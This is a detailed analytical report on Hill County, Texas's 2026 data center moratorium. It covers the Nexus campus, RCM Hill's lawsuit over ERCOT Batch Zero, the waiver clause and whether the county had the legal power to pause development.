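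The plan could still work, because Nexus may need far less water than that. In comparing a factory with a data center, Hillsboro put a typical hyperscale data center's use at 200 million gallons a year. Nexus could collect that much by capturing a tenth of the rain that falls on its land, and could store it in ten-foot-deep ponds covering about 60 acres. The figure is only a rough guide to Nexus's needs, because its power plant may also use water, while the company says its cooling technology will keep water use low.

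Nexus would find it harder to meet its water needs in a drought. The wastewater agreement provides at most 36.5 million gallons a year, less than a fifth of what a typical data center uses. If the ponds ran low, Nexus would need to pump more from its well, probably when its neighbors' wells were also under strain. How much Nexus is allowed to pump therefore matters more to those neighbors than how much rain it hopes to collect.

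Data Center Map also describes a plan to use a water-harvesting system from AirJoule Technologies that would use the data center's waste heat. The Lakelander's account of the company's presentations does not mention this plan.

### The tax abatement talks

A Texas county must create a reinvestment zone before it can consider a tax abatement there. The Hill County commissioners created one for the Nexus site on February 10, 2026, after a public hearing. They still had to negotiate an abatement agreement and hold another hearing on it before the company could receive a tax reduction.

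Nexus wanted to make payments in lieu of taxes, paying the county agreed amounts for ten years instead of bills based on the campus's appraised value each year. Megan Claydon, the company's senior vice president of finance and commercial, said in November that both sides would benefit from the predictability and that Nexus did not want "a free ride." Neither side published the proposed payments, so it is impossible to tell how large the tax break would have been.

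Residents asked the commissioners to refuse. At the February hearing, Amy Teal of Whitney complained that the public had not been allowed to record the November town hall and asked for a delay until Nexus held a meeting that people could record. A Nexus representative replied that he did not know who had asked for the recording ban and that the company had spoken to 250 people at the event. At later meetings, residents raised the loss of farmland, public safety and whether an abatement would be legal.

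On April 7 Brassell announced that Nexus had withdrawn its request and would not seek an abatement from the county (Lakelander's *nexus pulls out of county tax abatement negotiations* (2026)). The talks ended without an agreement, although the headline of KXXV's report refers to one.

Nexus gave the county no reason. Brassell suggested that the county's negotiating tactics might have been responsible, but said he wasn't sure. The company may also have decided that the tax break was not worth the public opposition or the county's conditions. Nexus went ahead with the campus anyway, so it evidently did not need the tax break.

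Holcomb had "mixed emotions" about the outcome. He told KXXV that the county had hoped to reduce the effects on nearby communities while securing an economic benefit for taxpayers. Without an abatement, the county could tax the campus at its full value, but it lost a chance to make the company's promises binding. An abatement is a contract, and the commissioners could have asked for limits on noise or water use in exchange for granting one. A county without zoning has few other ways to get such terms.

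Brassell also disputed Nexus's account of its relations with the county. He told KXXV that an online article was wrong to describe a community partnership between Nexus, Hubbard and Hill County.

The commissioners adopted the moratorium five weeks after Nexus withdrew. They had no agreement with the company by then, and the moratorium exempted at least part of its campus.

### One project or four buildings

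Nexus had started work by May 12, whether the county counted site preparation or only work on a building. Site preparation had been going on for six months, and the company's December announcement shows that it counted this as construction. Building 1's registration with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation gives a start date of January 6, 2026.

That date comes from Nexus, which did not register the building until June 11. But the moratorium had ended a week earlier, so the company had no obvious reason to give a false date to escape it.

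The exemption is hardest to apply to Building 2, whose registration gives a start date of June 30, 2026, seven weeks after the vote. Nexus could have started the building on time if the whole campus counted as one existing project, but the moratorium would have stopped it if the exemption applied to each building separately.

| Building | Registered | Listed start | Listed completion | Exempt if the campus is one project? | Exempt if each building is separate? |
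|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 11, 2026 | January 6, 2026 | October 29, 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | June 25, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | January 5, 2028 | Yes | No |
| 3 | November 17, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Probably not |
| 4 | November 17, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Probably not |

The campus-wide reading fits the reported wording better. The exemption was for existing "projects," and Brassell and the newspapers had always treated Nexus as one project. The county had also created a single reinvestment zone for the campus and negotiated over it as a whole. Nexus could also have argued that it bought the land and designed the site for four buildings, so stopping after the first would have disrupted work already under way.

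The building-by-building reading fits the order's purpose better. The commissioners wanted time to study the effects of large projects, and a second building of the same size would add to those effects. Under a campus-wide exemption, a developer that had started one building might also have claimed the right to add any number of others on the same land. If Nexus did plan an expansion like the one Cleanview lists, the county would have had to decide whether that was part of the existing project too.

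RCM Hill's complaint does not resolve the question. It mostly describes the order as a ban on the "commencement" of construction, which could apply to either a campus or a building. One passage says the order also restricted the "continuation" of data center development. Read literally, that might have put even Building 1 at risk, but it is hard to reconcile with an exemption for existing projects. RCM Hill was also trying to show that the order was sweeping, and its own project did not depend on how the county treated Nexus.

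The campus-wide reading therefore seems more likely, at least for the four buildings that Nexus had already announced. The commissioners would have had to decide first, and Nexus could then have challenged their decision in court or asked for a waiver. There is no sign that the commissioners ever ruled on Building 2.

Under the stricter reading, a full-year moratorium would have delayed the start of Building 2 by about ten and a half months. With the same construction time, Nexus would have finished the building in about November 2028 instead of January 2028. The county could have shortened the delay by adopting its new standards early. But the commissioners rescinded the order 26 days before the listed start date, so the moratorium did not directly delay the building under either reading.

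The power plant could have caused Nexus a bigger problem than Building 2, because the order also halted power generation projects. If the county had exempted only the structures Nexus had started, and the plant was not among them, Nexus could have kept working on Building 1 but not on the plant that would power it. A full-year halt would have ended in May 2027, five months before Building 1's planned completion, so Nexus might have had a finished data center without enough power to run it.

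The argument for treating the plant as part of the campus is strong, because Nexus had presented the two together and the plant was meant to power the buildings. But it is unclear whether Nexus had started building the plant by May 12. The state registrations cover only the data center buildings.

### Construction after the moratorium

Work at Hubbard seems to have continued through the moratorium. On June 5, the day after the rescission, the radio station B106 published *Data Center Construction Boom Breathes New Life Into Local Eateries*. The article describes crews at work on the site, and its writer, Tasha Stevens, said she saw them every day on her drive home. Stevens did not support the project, so she had little reason to exaggerate its progress.

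Polo's Pizza, less than two miles from the site, had managed with one server for nearly a decade, but its manager said business from the construction crews had created four new jobs, some of them for recent high school graduates. Nexus expects about 2,500 construction jobs over several years. Stevens said most data centers employ fewer than 30 people once they open, although a campus with four large buildings and its own power plant would probably need more.

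Nexus registered Building 2 on June 25, three weeks after the moratorium ended and five days before the planned start. The timing is weak evidence that the company had waited for the commissioners to back down. Nexus had registered Building 1 five months after starting it, so it does not seem to have thought it had to register early. The start date for Building 2 also fits a plan to build the campus in stages.

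The registration lists June 30 as the planned start date for Building 2 but does not show whether work began then. It lists no design firm, while the registration for Building 1 lists HDR Engineering. Nexus may have planned to reuse the Building 1 design, since the buildings have the same area and estimated cost. Neither registration lists a tenant, so the company may have started building before it had a customer for the space.

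Buildings 3 and 4 followed on November 17, according to Zabalist. Each has the same area and estimated cost as each of the first two. Claydon had spoken of investing billions of dollars in the county. The registered total of $1.6 billion could be consistent with that if it excludes the power plant and the computers.

Nexus registered those two buildings a month after Williams reported the statewide halt on new data center developments. If the halt was still in force, the state faced the question of whether another building on an existing campus counts as a new development. Hill County had avoided much the same question in June. Registering the buildings suggests that Nexus expected to be able to build them, but registration does not give it permission.

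By December 2026 Nexus had registered all four buildings it had announced, and there was no public sign that it had abandoned or suspended the campus. The known planned completion dates were all still in the future.

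## The conditions for lifting the moratorium and the one known waiver request

A developer without an exemption like Nexus's could not start building until the order ended or the commissioners granted its project a waiver under Section 4. The order would expire after 12 months, or sooner if the commissioners adopted new infrastructure and public safety standards.

| Way out | Who controlled it | What a developer had to show | Projects freed |
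|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 months run out | Nobody | Nothing | All |
| New standards | The commissioners | Nothing, though it might have to meet the standards afterward | All |
| Waiver | The commissioners | Compliance with state and federal law, and apparently steps to limit the project's effects | One |

The commissioners could also repeal the order whenever they liked, as they did on June 4, and a court could strike it down.

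Expiry in May 2027 was the only one of the three conditions for lifting the moratorium that had a date. A developer with land under contract might not have been able to wait that long, because the contract could have expired first. The restrictions could also have continued past May 2027 if a majority of the commissioners had voted for a second moratorium.

Developers had no control over when the county adopted the new standards needed to end the moratorium, and the published accounts of the order do not define those standards. The commissioners could therefore have adopted a short document within weeks and declared the condition met, or kept the moratorium in force all year by leaving the standards unfinished.

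### What Section 4 asked for

FOX 4 reported that the county could lift the pause "under specific circumstances" but did not list them. RCM Hill attacks the waiver clause in its complaint, which gives the most detailed account of it. According to the complaint, the commissioners had to make certain findings before granting a waiver, and the applicant had to show that it complied with state and federal laws. The complaint also mentions "procedures and mitigation measures," but the sentence is incomplete, so it is less clear what a developer had to offer.

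RCM Hill objected that Section 4 was called a waiver process but did not contain one. The section did not specify what an application should include, when the commissioners had to answer, on what grounds they would approve or refuse, or which state and federal laws the applicant had to show it was obeying.

The complaint overstates the lack of standards. It calls them "impermissibly vague" in one sentence and says in the next that there were none. A duty to show compliance with state and federal law is a standard, although not a very useful one here. Every project has to obey those laws anyway, and a developer at an early stage often can't prove that it will because it doesn't yet have its air permit or its well. The decision would probably have depended on the mitigation measures, and the complaint doesn't indicate how much mitigation would have been enough.

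The county had a reasonable excuse for not setting precise limits, since it first wanted to spend the year studying the effects of large projects. A loosely worded waiver would also have let the commissioners exempt an obviously harmless project. The order's size threshold was so low that a local business might have needed a waiver for a large server room.

For a big project, though, a waiver was hard to reconcile with the purpose of the moratorium, because the commissioners would have been judging the project's effects before they had studied them. At the May 26 meeting, a resident asked them to reject all waiver requests until further studies were complete, according to the Lakelander. If they had agreed, waivers would have become available only shortly before the new standards ended the moratorium anyway.

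The missing deadlines are the more convincing part of RCM Hill's objection. Without a deadline, the commissioners could leave a request undecided until the moratorium expired, which would have the same effect as refusing it. The need for study does not explain the omission, because the county could have promised an answer within 60 days without knowing anything more about its groundwater.

### Why RCM Hill did not apply

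On May 13, the day after the vote, RCM Hill demanded in writing that the county rescind the moratorium by May 20. It sued a week after that deadline passed, without first asking for a waiver.

RCM Hill's reason was that the county had no power to adopt the moratorium and so could not make anyone apply for relief from it. The company also argued that the waiver standards were unconstitutional and that applying would be futile. It needed to address this because the county could have argued in court that RCM Hill still had a way to get permission and had not tried it.

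A waiver might have solved RCM Hill's most urgent problem. The company wanted to stay in Batch Zero, a one-time joint study in which ERCOT allots grid capacity to large new electricity users. To stay in, it had to attest by July 10 that it either held every discretionary approval it needed (permission a government body is free to grant or refuse) or needed none. A waiver would have let it attest that it held them all.

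But the commissioners would have had to grant a waiver in time. After the vote, they had three regular meetings before July 10, on May 26, June 9 and June 23, although they could call special ones. Applying would also have weakened RCM Hill's position that the county had no say in the matter. With so little time, the company may have thought a lawsuit was the more reliable way to pressure the county.

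### Abbott Land Holdings' request

Abbott Land Holdings, LLC is the only company known to have applied for a waiver. Its request, for a 270-acre project near county road HCR 3106, was on the agenda for June 4. The Lakelander reported that the commissioners did not need to act on it once they rescinded the moratorium.

The newspaper's earlier preview of the meeting, *Precinct 3 commissioner's resignation on court agenda* (2026), had instead said that RCM Hill submitted a waiver request for a data center on HCR 3106. The later report is almost certainly correct, because RCM Hill's site was about three times as large and the company had told a federal court eight days before the meeting that it did not have to apply. The agenda also included a closed session on RCM Hill's lawsuit, so the preview may have confused the two items.

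The project was very probably a data center. KXXV's *RCM Hill to continue with lawsuit against Hill County* calls it the "Abbott Holding Data Center," and people at the June 4 meeting spoke of it as one. Addilee Strickland, president of the Abbott Volunteer Fire Department, said the site was a mile from homes in downtown Abbott, a mile and a quarter from the school and a mile and a half from Interstate 35. She expected a fire there to close the highway.

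Strickland's department has 20 volunteers. She acknowledged that firefighters had contained the data center fires she knew of that year, but said those fires were in major cities that had the means to contain them. Victoria Cartagena, who lives five miles from the site, waited almost five hours at the meeting, hoping the commissioners would keep the moratorium. She had already moved once, from just outside Hubbard, because of wind turbines.

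The county wanted to study emergency response, among other subjects, and Abbott was an example of the problem. If Section 4 did require mitigation, the company could have offered to pay for equipment or keep its own fire crew on the site. There is no public account of what, if anything, it offered.

The commissioners would probably not have granted the waiver quickly. Hawkins and Lake, the two who had voted against the moratorium, might have supported a waiver to avoid enforcing an order they considered illegal. But they would have needed at least one of the three who had voted for it. Brassell had said at the May meeting that his message to data center developers was "we don't want you here," according to the Lakelander. Hawkins had submitted his resignation, which the court expected to accept on June 4. Lake would then have been the only opponent of the moratorium on a court of four until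 someone replaced Hawkins.

Applying for the waiver also put the company's name and location on a public agenda, where opponents of the project could find them.

### Who is behind the company

The reports on the waiver request do not name Abbott Land Holdings' owners. The company's name suggests that it was formed to hold this particular land, in which case a different company might build and run the data center. The development checklist that the commissioners adopted on June 4 includes a question about who owns a project, so the owners may have to identify themselves if they ask the county for a road agreement or another discretionary decision.

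The company may have made the Abbott-area inquiry that Brassell mentioned in February. Residents had complained about an Abbott project even earlier. The Lakelander's *Court hears opposition to data center* (2025) reports that three of them asked the commissioners for help on September 9, 2025, eight months before the moratorium. John Gerik said a real estate broker was seriously negotiating with three landowners near his home, just outside Abbott's city limits. The data center would cover more than 500 acres and surround his seven-acre property on three sides. Gerik said he had consulted attorneys and county officials and learned that nobody could stop it.

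A plan for more than 500 acres could have shrunk to 270 if some landowners refused to sell. John Blaha told the commissioners that he had turned down an offer for his land and knew of two other landowners who had rejected "staggering amounts of money." The location also fits, since both projects were on the edge of the same small town.

The September proposal could instead have been an early version of RCM Hill's project. RCM Hill was signing contracts with neighboring landowners at the time, and it ended up with a larger site. That would also explain why Brassell apparently did not mention RCM Hill in February. But news reports place RCM Hill's site near Hillsboro, not Abbott, so Abbott Land Holdings is the better match. No source directly connects Abbott Land Holdings to either the September proposal or the inquiry Brassell mentioned.

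### The project after June 4

The rescission gave Abbott Land Holdings what it had asked for, and gave every other project the same freedom. The company still seemed to be planning to build a week later, on June 11, when Belefanti (2026) reported in *Data center plans spark concern for Central Texas fire department* that Abbott's fire department was not prepared for data centers to come to the neighborhood. The company was probably not one of the "less desirable" developers that Brassell said had left the county, because its request for permission to build was still on the agenda on the day of the rescission.

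There are no later public reports that Abbott Land Holdings began construction, sold the land or withdrew by December 2026. The project that KXXV reported in November was probably a different one, because the company behind it was still exploring a property outside Hillsboro, while Abbott Land Holdings had already chosen a site near Abbott. Abbott Land Holdings may have been waiting, since a data center that depends on the public grid could not have made much progress while ERCOT's connection process was on hold.

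### Whether the moratorium met its own condition

The commissioners adopted the checklist at the meeting where they ended the moratorium, so the order could appear to have expired on its own terms, with new standards in place. Holcomb's remarks partly support this reading. He referred to the development rules on the agenda and said that "some of our goals — not all of our goals — have been achieved." Brassell told Goldenstein that the moratorium had given the county time to put the checklist together.

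The sequence of votes, however, suggests that the checklist was not the set of standards the order called for. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium before taking up the checklist. If the checklist had been those standards, adopting it would have ended the moratorium without a vote to rescind.

The checklist also falls short of what the order seems to have required. It lists the documents and studies a developer must submit, but published accounts of it mention no limits on noise or water use. Residents had proposed it, so it did not come from the county's own studies, and the commissioners were only beginning to look for engineers to review projects. The commissioners considered national fire safety standards, which would have been more clearly a public safety standard, but postponed them. Greg Brown, president of one of the county's emergency services districts, had warned that the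 fire standards could close about five volunteer fire departments within six months.

Liability, the reason Holcomb and Crumpton gave, better explains the rescission. KERA News reported that county leaders wanted to protect taxpayers. The county attorney, David Holmes, said on June 9 that officials had hoped the rescission would end the lawsuit quickly, according to The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) also treats the rescission as a response to the suit, and the checklist as a replacement for the moratorium. The checklist probably made the vote easier for the moratorium's supporters, but they are unlikely to have rescinded the order so soon without the lawsuit.

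If the condition had been met, the county could have said that it got the safeguards it wanted and deliberately released the projects. It would also have been treating the checklist as the standard projects had to meet before construction. That might have left RCM Hill with much the same difficulty, because the company needed to tell ERCOT that no county approval stood in its way.

The county released the projects from the moratorium because of liability, before it knew how they would affect its roads, water and fire departments. Abbott Land Holdings did not have to show that it had a plan for a fire near the school or the interstate. The commissioners never ruled on a waiver request, so nobody learned what Section 4 would have required in practice.

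The commissioners could still have voted for another moratorium, which is why RCM Hill had wanted the county to rescind the order "irrevocably". But a second moratorium would have exposed the county to the same legal claims as the first.

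## How the moratorium threatened a project that had not broken ground: RCM Hill's Project Aquila

The most urgent deadlines for Project Aquila came from the grid operator. RCM Hill's May 27 complaint gives no planned start date for construction. RCM Hill argued that the moratorium would make the project lose its place in Batch Zero that summer, long before construction began, and that this would delay the project or end it.

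Nearly everything publicly known about the project comes from that complaint, which the company wrote to win a lawsuit. ERCOT's rules only partly support the complaint's most important claim.

### The project before the vote

RCM Hill said it develops real estate suitable for data centers. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) gives the highest demand the Texas grid has met as 85,508 megawatts. Project Aquila's 1,235 megawatts would be about 1.4 percent of that.

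The company had agreed to pay more than $80 million for its four adjoining tracts. It said it had confirmed that the land was outside all cities and the surrounding zones where Texas cities have some control over development.

The complaint gives the company's spending as nearly $1 million in one passage and more than $800,000 in another. The money went toward deposits, surveys, and studies of wetlands, water, gas supply and other subjects. The complaint itemizes only about a third of the spending: the $183,000 for the grid study and a $100,000 deposit to Hilco Electric Cooperative, a local utility.

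Brassell's letter about zoning and permits was on the commissioners court's letterhead, and RCM Hill presented it as the court's confirmation that the data center needed no county approval. But in the passage the company quoted, Brassell only described the rules that applied to everyone in the county and did not promise that they would stay the same. The letter was still useful to RCM Hill as an official statement it could show to its utility and to ERCOT.

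### How Batch Zero works

Before Batch Zero, transmission companies, which own the high-voltage lines, studied each large project separately. Batch Zero is a joint study that also identifies the new lines the projects would need. It covers data centers and other users that need at least 75 megawatts, according to Nguyen in *Public Utility Commission of Texas Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Deadline Extensions*.

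The rules are in ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2026), a section of its planning guide. For a project like Aquila, the original schedule was:

1. By July 10, 2026, the developer had to have an approved grid study and give its utility the technical data for the project. RCM Hill understood this to be the deadline for its attestations (sworn statements) as well.
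2. By July 24, the utility had to pass the information to ERCOT and confirm that the developer had posted a deposit.
3. By August 7, ERCOT would tell the utilities how it had classified each project.
4. By April 9, 2027, ERCOT would report how much power each project could have in each year from 2028 to 2032.
5. The developer would then sign an agreement to connect on those terms, or lose its place.

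ERCOT's August classification had three possible results. ERCOT treats the most advanced projects as "base load," which means it assumes the grid will serve them and does not restudy their demand. A "studied load" is also in Batch Zero, but ERCOT decides how much power it can have. Any other project has to wait for a later batch.

RCM Hill said Aquila had qualified as a studied load. In August 2025, a consultant finished the first of the project's two main grid studies, a steady-state study, which tests whether lines and equipment would stay within their limits with the new demand. The other, a stability study, tests whether the grid would recover from a sudden disturbance. In January 2026, the board of Brazos Electric Power Cooperative approved a preliminary budget for the equipment that would connect the site.

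On May 12, an engineer at Lone Star Transmission called RCM Hill to say ERCOT had approved both studies. The commissioners adopted the moratorium the same day.

RCM Hill called its eligibility an "immensely valuable" entitlement, but ERCOT does not guarantee a studied project the power it requests, and could have allotted Aquila much less than 1,235 megawatts. For an ordinary project of Aquila's size, ERCOT treats an allotment under 100 megawatts in a given year as zero. ERCOT also does not let a single grid fault disconnect more than 1,000 megawatts of a Batch Zero project's demand, so Aquila would probably have needed more than one connection.

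### Why a waiver clause did not help

RCM Hill was worried about the rule requiring it to attest that it held every discretionary approval or needed none. ERCOT gives zoning, special use permits and conditional use permits as examples of these approvals. A developer that attests it needs none must also explain why.

Before May 12, RCM Hill could attest that it needed no discretionary approval and point to Brassell's letter. The moratorium made that much harder. A ban without exceptions would have left no approval to obtain, although RCM Hill could hardly have told ERCOT that the county was not an obstacle. But the order had a waiver clause, and a waiver was a discretionary approval because the commissioners could grant or refuse it. RCM Hill needed a waiver and didn't have one, so it could not have truthfully said either that it needed no discretionary approval or that it had obtained the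 one it needed.

It would have been risky for the company to attest that it needed no approval because the moratorium was void, as it was arguing in court. The attestation had to be notarized, and ERCOT could ask for evidence at any time until April 9, 2027. If ERCOT found the statement materially false, it would remove the project from Batch Zero. RCM Hill therefore had good reason to want a court ruling or a rescission before it signed.

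### Whether the rule applied to Project Aquila

In the rules that ERCOT adopted, the approvals attestation is a condition of only one route into Batch Zero, and that route is for base load. A studied load does not have to make it. It needs:

- an approved steady-state or stability study
- a lease, deed, purchase contract or option for enough land
- a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt
- a set of disclosures about the project

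One of the disclosures covers discretionary approvals, but the developer only has to report its plans and progress in getting them. RCM Hill could have disclosed the county's moratorium and its own lawsuit to overturn it. The moratorium would not have disqualified Aquila as a studied load.

The complaint does not clearly distinguish base load from studied load. It describes Aquila as an approved studied load but says the project could lose its "base-load eligibility." It also quotes ERCOT's rule as excluding any project that does not meet the "requirements described," but ends the quotation there. In the adopted rule, the sentence continues with the requirements for base load or those for a studied load, so a project has to meet only one set. Another provision lets a project with valid studies enter as a studied load if it fails one of the other base-load conditions.

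Some of this may be because RCM Hill's complaint relied on a draft of the rules, which ERCOT's staff had proposed on May 15. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026) shows that the rules were still awaiting final approval on May 19. The state's Public Utility Commission approved them on June 18, and they took effect on July 11, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). The May draft may have been stricter, although the section numbers that the complaint cites for the two categories are the same in the final rules. A cautious developer could reasonably have worried in late May about how the rules would turn out, but RCM Hill told the court that Aquila's removal was "almost certain."

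The moratorium blocked the base-load route that requires approvals, but RCM Hill probably could not have used that route anyway. Under the adopted rules, that route also requires a binding contract with a general contractor for the whole project and another for the substation, and neither appears in the complaint. A different base-load route does not require the approvals, but the developer must have a customer under contract for at least five years, and RCM Hill was still talking to possible tenants.

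RCM Hill's complaint gives two estimates of how long Aquila would be delayed if it missed Batch Zero, one of a year or more and one of roughly two years. The Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026) repeated only the longer figure. The Energy Mag reported in June that ERCOT expected to finish Batch Zero's transmission plan in fall 2027. If ERCOT started studying the next group then and took nine months, as it planned to for Batch Zero, the results would come in mid-2028. The shorter estimate is more plausible because that is a little over a year after Batch Zero's results.

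The ban on construction might have delayed the company much less. A full-year moratorium would have ended in May 2027, about a month after ERCOT was due to report how much power Aquila could have. A load that ERCOT had studied also could not start drawing power before January 2028. RCM Hill might have wanted to start building before ERCOT reported, but that would have been a large risk.

### Money spent, money owed and profit hoped for

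RCM Hill wrote that the moratorium exposed the county to more than $100 million in liabilities and damages, and elsewhere warned of losses in the hundreds of millions. It did not show how it had calculated either figure. News reports, including KXXV's *$100M lawsuit filed against Hill County officials over data center moratorium*, described the case as a $100 million lawsuit, but the company did not ask for that amount and left the court to decide the sum.

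| Amount | What it was for | Had RCM Hill paid it by May 27, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $1 million | Deposits, surveys and studies | Yes |
| More than $80 million | The land | No, apart from any deposits |
| $61.75 million | The Batch Zero deposit | No |
| More than $100 million | The county's possible liability | Not an expense |

Only the first row shows money the company had already spent. Most of it would have been wasted if the moratorium had ended the project. But the land contracts and studies were still useful after 23 days, and RCM Hill could continue using them once the county rescinded the order.

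RCM Hill based a much larger claim on the price of the land. It had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre, roughly 14 times the appraised $7,100. That came to $80 million for 800 acres appraised at about $5.7 million. The company argued that without the right to build a data center, its contracts were worth "less than zero" because they committed it to overpaying for farmland by more than $74 million.

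That is true only if RCM Hill had to complete the purchases. Developers' contracts often let them cancel before closing. If RCM Hill's did, the company could have lost its deposits but not the $74 million, and the landowners would have lost the sale. The complaint does not describe the cancellation terms. The argument also depends on treating a one-year pause as permanent. A buyer who expected to be able to build in May 2027 would still have paid far more than the price of farmland.

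The Batch Zero deposit was $50,000 for each of Aquila's 1,235 megawatts, or $61.75 million. RCM Hill would have owed it with or without the moratorium, and the company described it as partly refundable. ERCOT's rules allow a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a parent company with a good credit rating, so RCM Hill did not necessarily need the whole sum in cash.

Together, the land and the deposit would have cost almost $142 million, more than 140 times what RCM Hill had spent. The company therefore depended on outside funding, and the moratorium may have done the most damage by making that funding harder to raise.

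The rest of the claim seems to be mostly profit that RCM Hill hoped to make. A claim of more than $100 million is at least 100 times what the company had spent. A developer can make that kind of return because land with a large supply of power can be worth much more than the same land without it. To make $100 million by reselling the site, RCM Hill would have needed about $225,000 an acre, even before its other costs. It would also have needed the deposit, a large enough allotment from ERCOT and a buyer or tenant, none of which it had on May 12.

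### The alleged loss of tenants and investors

RCM Hill said Aquila had attracted "significant interest" from the largest technology companies and from colocation providers, which rent out space in their data centers. It said its talks with them stopped abruptly when the moratorium made national news. According to the complaint, investors and lenders also lost interest in funding the deposit once RCM Hill told them about the order.

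This is plausible, but the company did not prove it. The complaint does not name any tenant or investor or mention a signed offer. It also describes the talks with tenants as paused until the moratorium's legality was settled, so they could have resumed after June 4. One of the funding sources' worries was "probable litigation with Hill County," which RCM Hill itself would start, though in response to the moratorium.

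The best argument that even a brief moratorium did harm is that RCM Hill had little time left to raise the deposit. The company had 73 days between the vote on May 12 and the July 24 deadline, and the moratorium was in force for 23 of them. It still had 50 days after the rescission, but it had to persuade investors that the county would not try again. Brassell had made that harder by saying publicly that he did not want data centers.

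If RCM Hill had failed to raise the money in time, Aquila would have missed Batch Zero even without the approvals rule. The moratorium could have contributed to a failure to raise the money, but raising $61.75 million for a site with no tenant would have been difficult anyway, and the complaint does not show that any investor had been ready to commit.

### What happened after the rescission

The commissioners rescinded the moratorium 36 days before the July 10 deadline, so it was no longer an obstacle if RCM Hill still wanted to make the approvals attestation. The company had dropped its lawsuit by mid-July. In the settlement, the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. That was about 0.1% of the $100 million in the headlines, and KXXV did not report any payment for lost business.

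KXXV's report on the settlement described the campus as still proposed. There are no later public reports that RCM Hill had posted the deposit, bought the land, found a tenant, started building or abandoned the project by December 2026.

It is not publicly known whether Aquila entered Batch Zero. ERCOT treats information about individual customers as confidential, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that the project failed to get in. About 300 data centers were going through the process in August, according to Utility Dive (2026).

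If Aquila was one of them, the state soon delayed it much longer than the county had. After Governor Abbott ordered his audit on August 3, ERCOT announced that it would miss its August 7 deadline for classifying projects (Soos, 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*). The Public Utility Commission extended the deadline to August 31.

Nguyen reported that every project would remain on hold until ERCOT published the audit results on December 10 and the commission met a week later. By early December, the hold had lasted four months, more than five times as long as the moratorium. Utility Dive also reported that ERCOT would not finish the Batch Zero study by April 9, 2027, and did not yet know the new date. The delay affected every project in the batch, including those in counties that had never considered a moratorium.

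Utility Dive described Abbott's order as a halt on new grid connections, which is narrower than the halt on all new data center developments that Williams reported in October. If Utility Dive is right, RCM Hill could have started building during the audit, but it would have had little reason to without knowing when it could get power or how much.

Utility Dive reported that sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process, so RCM Hill could have avoided the wait by generating all of its own power. The company had paid for studies of gas supply and power generation, so it had at least looked into generating power on the site. But it called Batch Zero crucial to the project in its complaint, and there is no sign that it changed its plans.

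In November, an unnamed company was considering a property outside Hillsboro. This could be the Aquila land if RCM Hill's contracts had expired or RCM Hill was looking for a buyer, but KXXV did not connect the proposal to RCM Hill.

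## Whether the county could lawfully stop the projects, and the checklist that replaced the moratorium

Hill County almost certainly had no power to impose the moratorium. No court ruled on the question, because RCM Hill dropped its lawsuit in July 2026. But the county attorney had told the commissioners before the vote that they lacked the authority, and two of the three officials who voted for the order said at the same meeting that it was illegal.

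It was much less clear that the county owed RCM Hill any money.

### Why the county probably lacked the power

A Texas county can do only what the state constitution or a statute authorizes, whereas a large city can generally do anything that state law does not forbid. RCM Hill relied on *State v. Hollins*, a 2020 case in which the Texas Supreme Court stopped the Harris County clerk from mailing ballot applications to every registered voter because no statute gave him that power.

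A statute can also grant a power by implication, but the county has to show that the power is indispensable, not just convenient, to something a statute expressly allows it to do. If there is reasonable doubt that the power exists, courts decide against the county.

RCM Hill argued that no Texas statute lets a county halt construction, and the county does not appear to have cited one. According to the company, the order referred to the public welfare and the county's duties but did not name the statutes that imposed those duties.

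Chapter 212 of the Texas Local Government Code sets out when a city can pause development. According to The Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026), County Attorney David Holmes told the commissioners that this authority did not extend to counties. He added that even a city could adopt at most two three-month moratoriums, so Hill County was claiming the power to pause development for twice as long as any city could.

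State Senator Paul Bettencourt, who chairs the Senate's local government committee, had made a similar argument in February, when Hood County was considering its own moratorium. He and State Representative Jared Patterson had passed House Bill 2559, a law on city moratoriums, in 2025. They wrote that they would have included counties in the law if counties had the power to impose moratoriums, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County rejects citizen pleas for moratorium on data centers*.

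That argument is not conclusive, since legislators could have left counties out because they never thought about them. But the reason for the omission hardly matters under the rule in *Hollins*, because a county has no power without a grant from the legislature.

The closest precedent was opinion AC-0003, from August 2023, in which the Texas attorney general's office concluded that Franklin County, in northeast Texas, could not adopt a moratorium on solar power. Holmes called the situation "very analogous." Attorney general opinions do not bind courts, but judges often give them weight, and a halt on solar farms is hard to distinguish from a halt on data centers.

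Hood County had a better legal argument for a moratorium than Hill County but did not adopt one. Its proposal cited Chapter 231, Subchapter K, of the Local Government Code, which gives Hood County some special planning powers. Hill County had no comparable statute to cite. The Hood County attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm all advised that Hood County could not impose a moratorium, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County rejects data center moratorium pressures DA on appraisal district audit*. Hood's commissioners voted down the moratorium twice and asked the attorney general to clarify their powers, as E&E News' *North Texas county explores data center moratorium* reported.

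Bettencourt and Patterson addressed their letter to Attorney General Ken Paxton, under the subject line "Proposed Illegal County Moratorium on Development," and also asked him to investigate any county that tried to adopt one. Holmes warned the Hill County commissioners that they would "quickly be in litigation," perhaps with Paxton's office and certainly with developers. The county did end up in litigation with developers, but there is no sign that Paxton sued.

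### The best case for the county

Texas counties have express duties over roads, drainage, floodplains and the subdivision of land. The county could have argued that heavy construction might ruin a road or flood a neighbor's land before the commissioners had set any standards, so they needed a short pause to carry out those duties. The order fit this argument fairly well because it required officials to study roads and drainage, among other subjects.

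The moratorium is hard to justify as "indispensable" because a county can protect its roads without stopping construction, by limiting truck weights or negotiating repairs with a developer. The order also halted data centers on sites with no road or drainage problem, but did not stop other heavy industries that could do as much damage.

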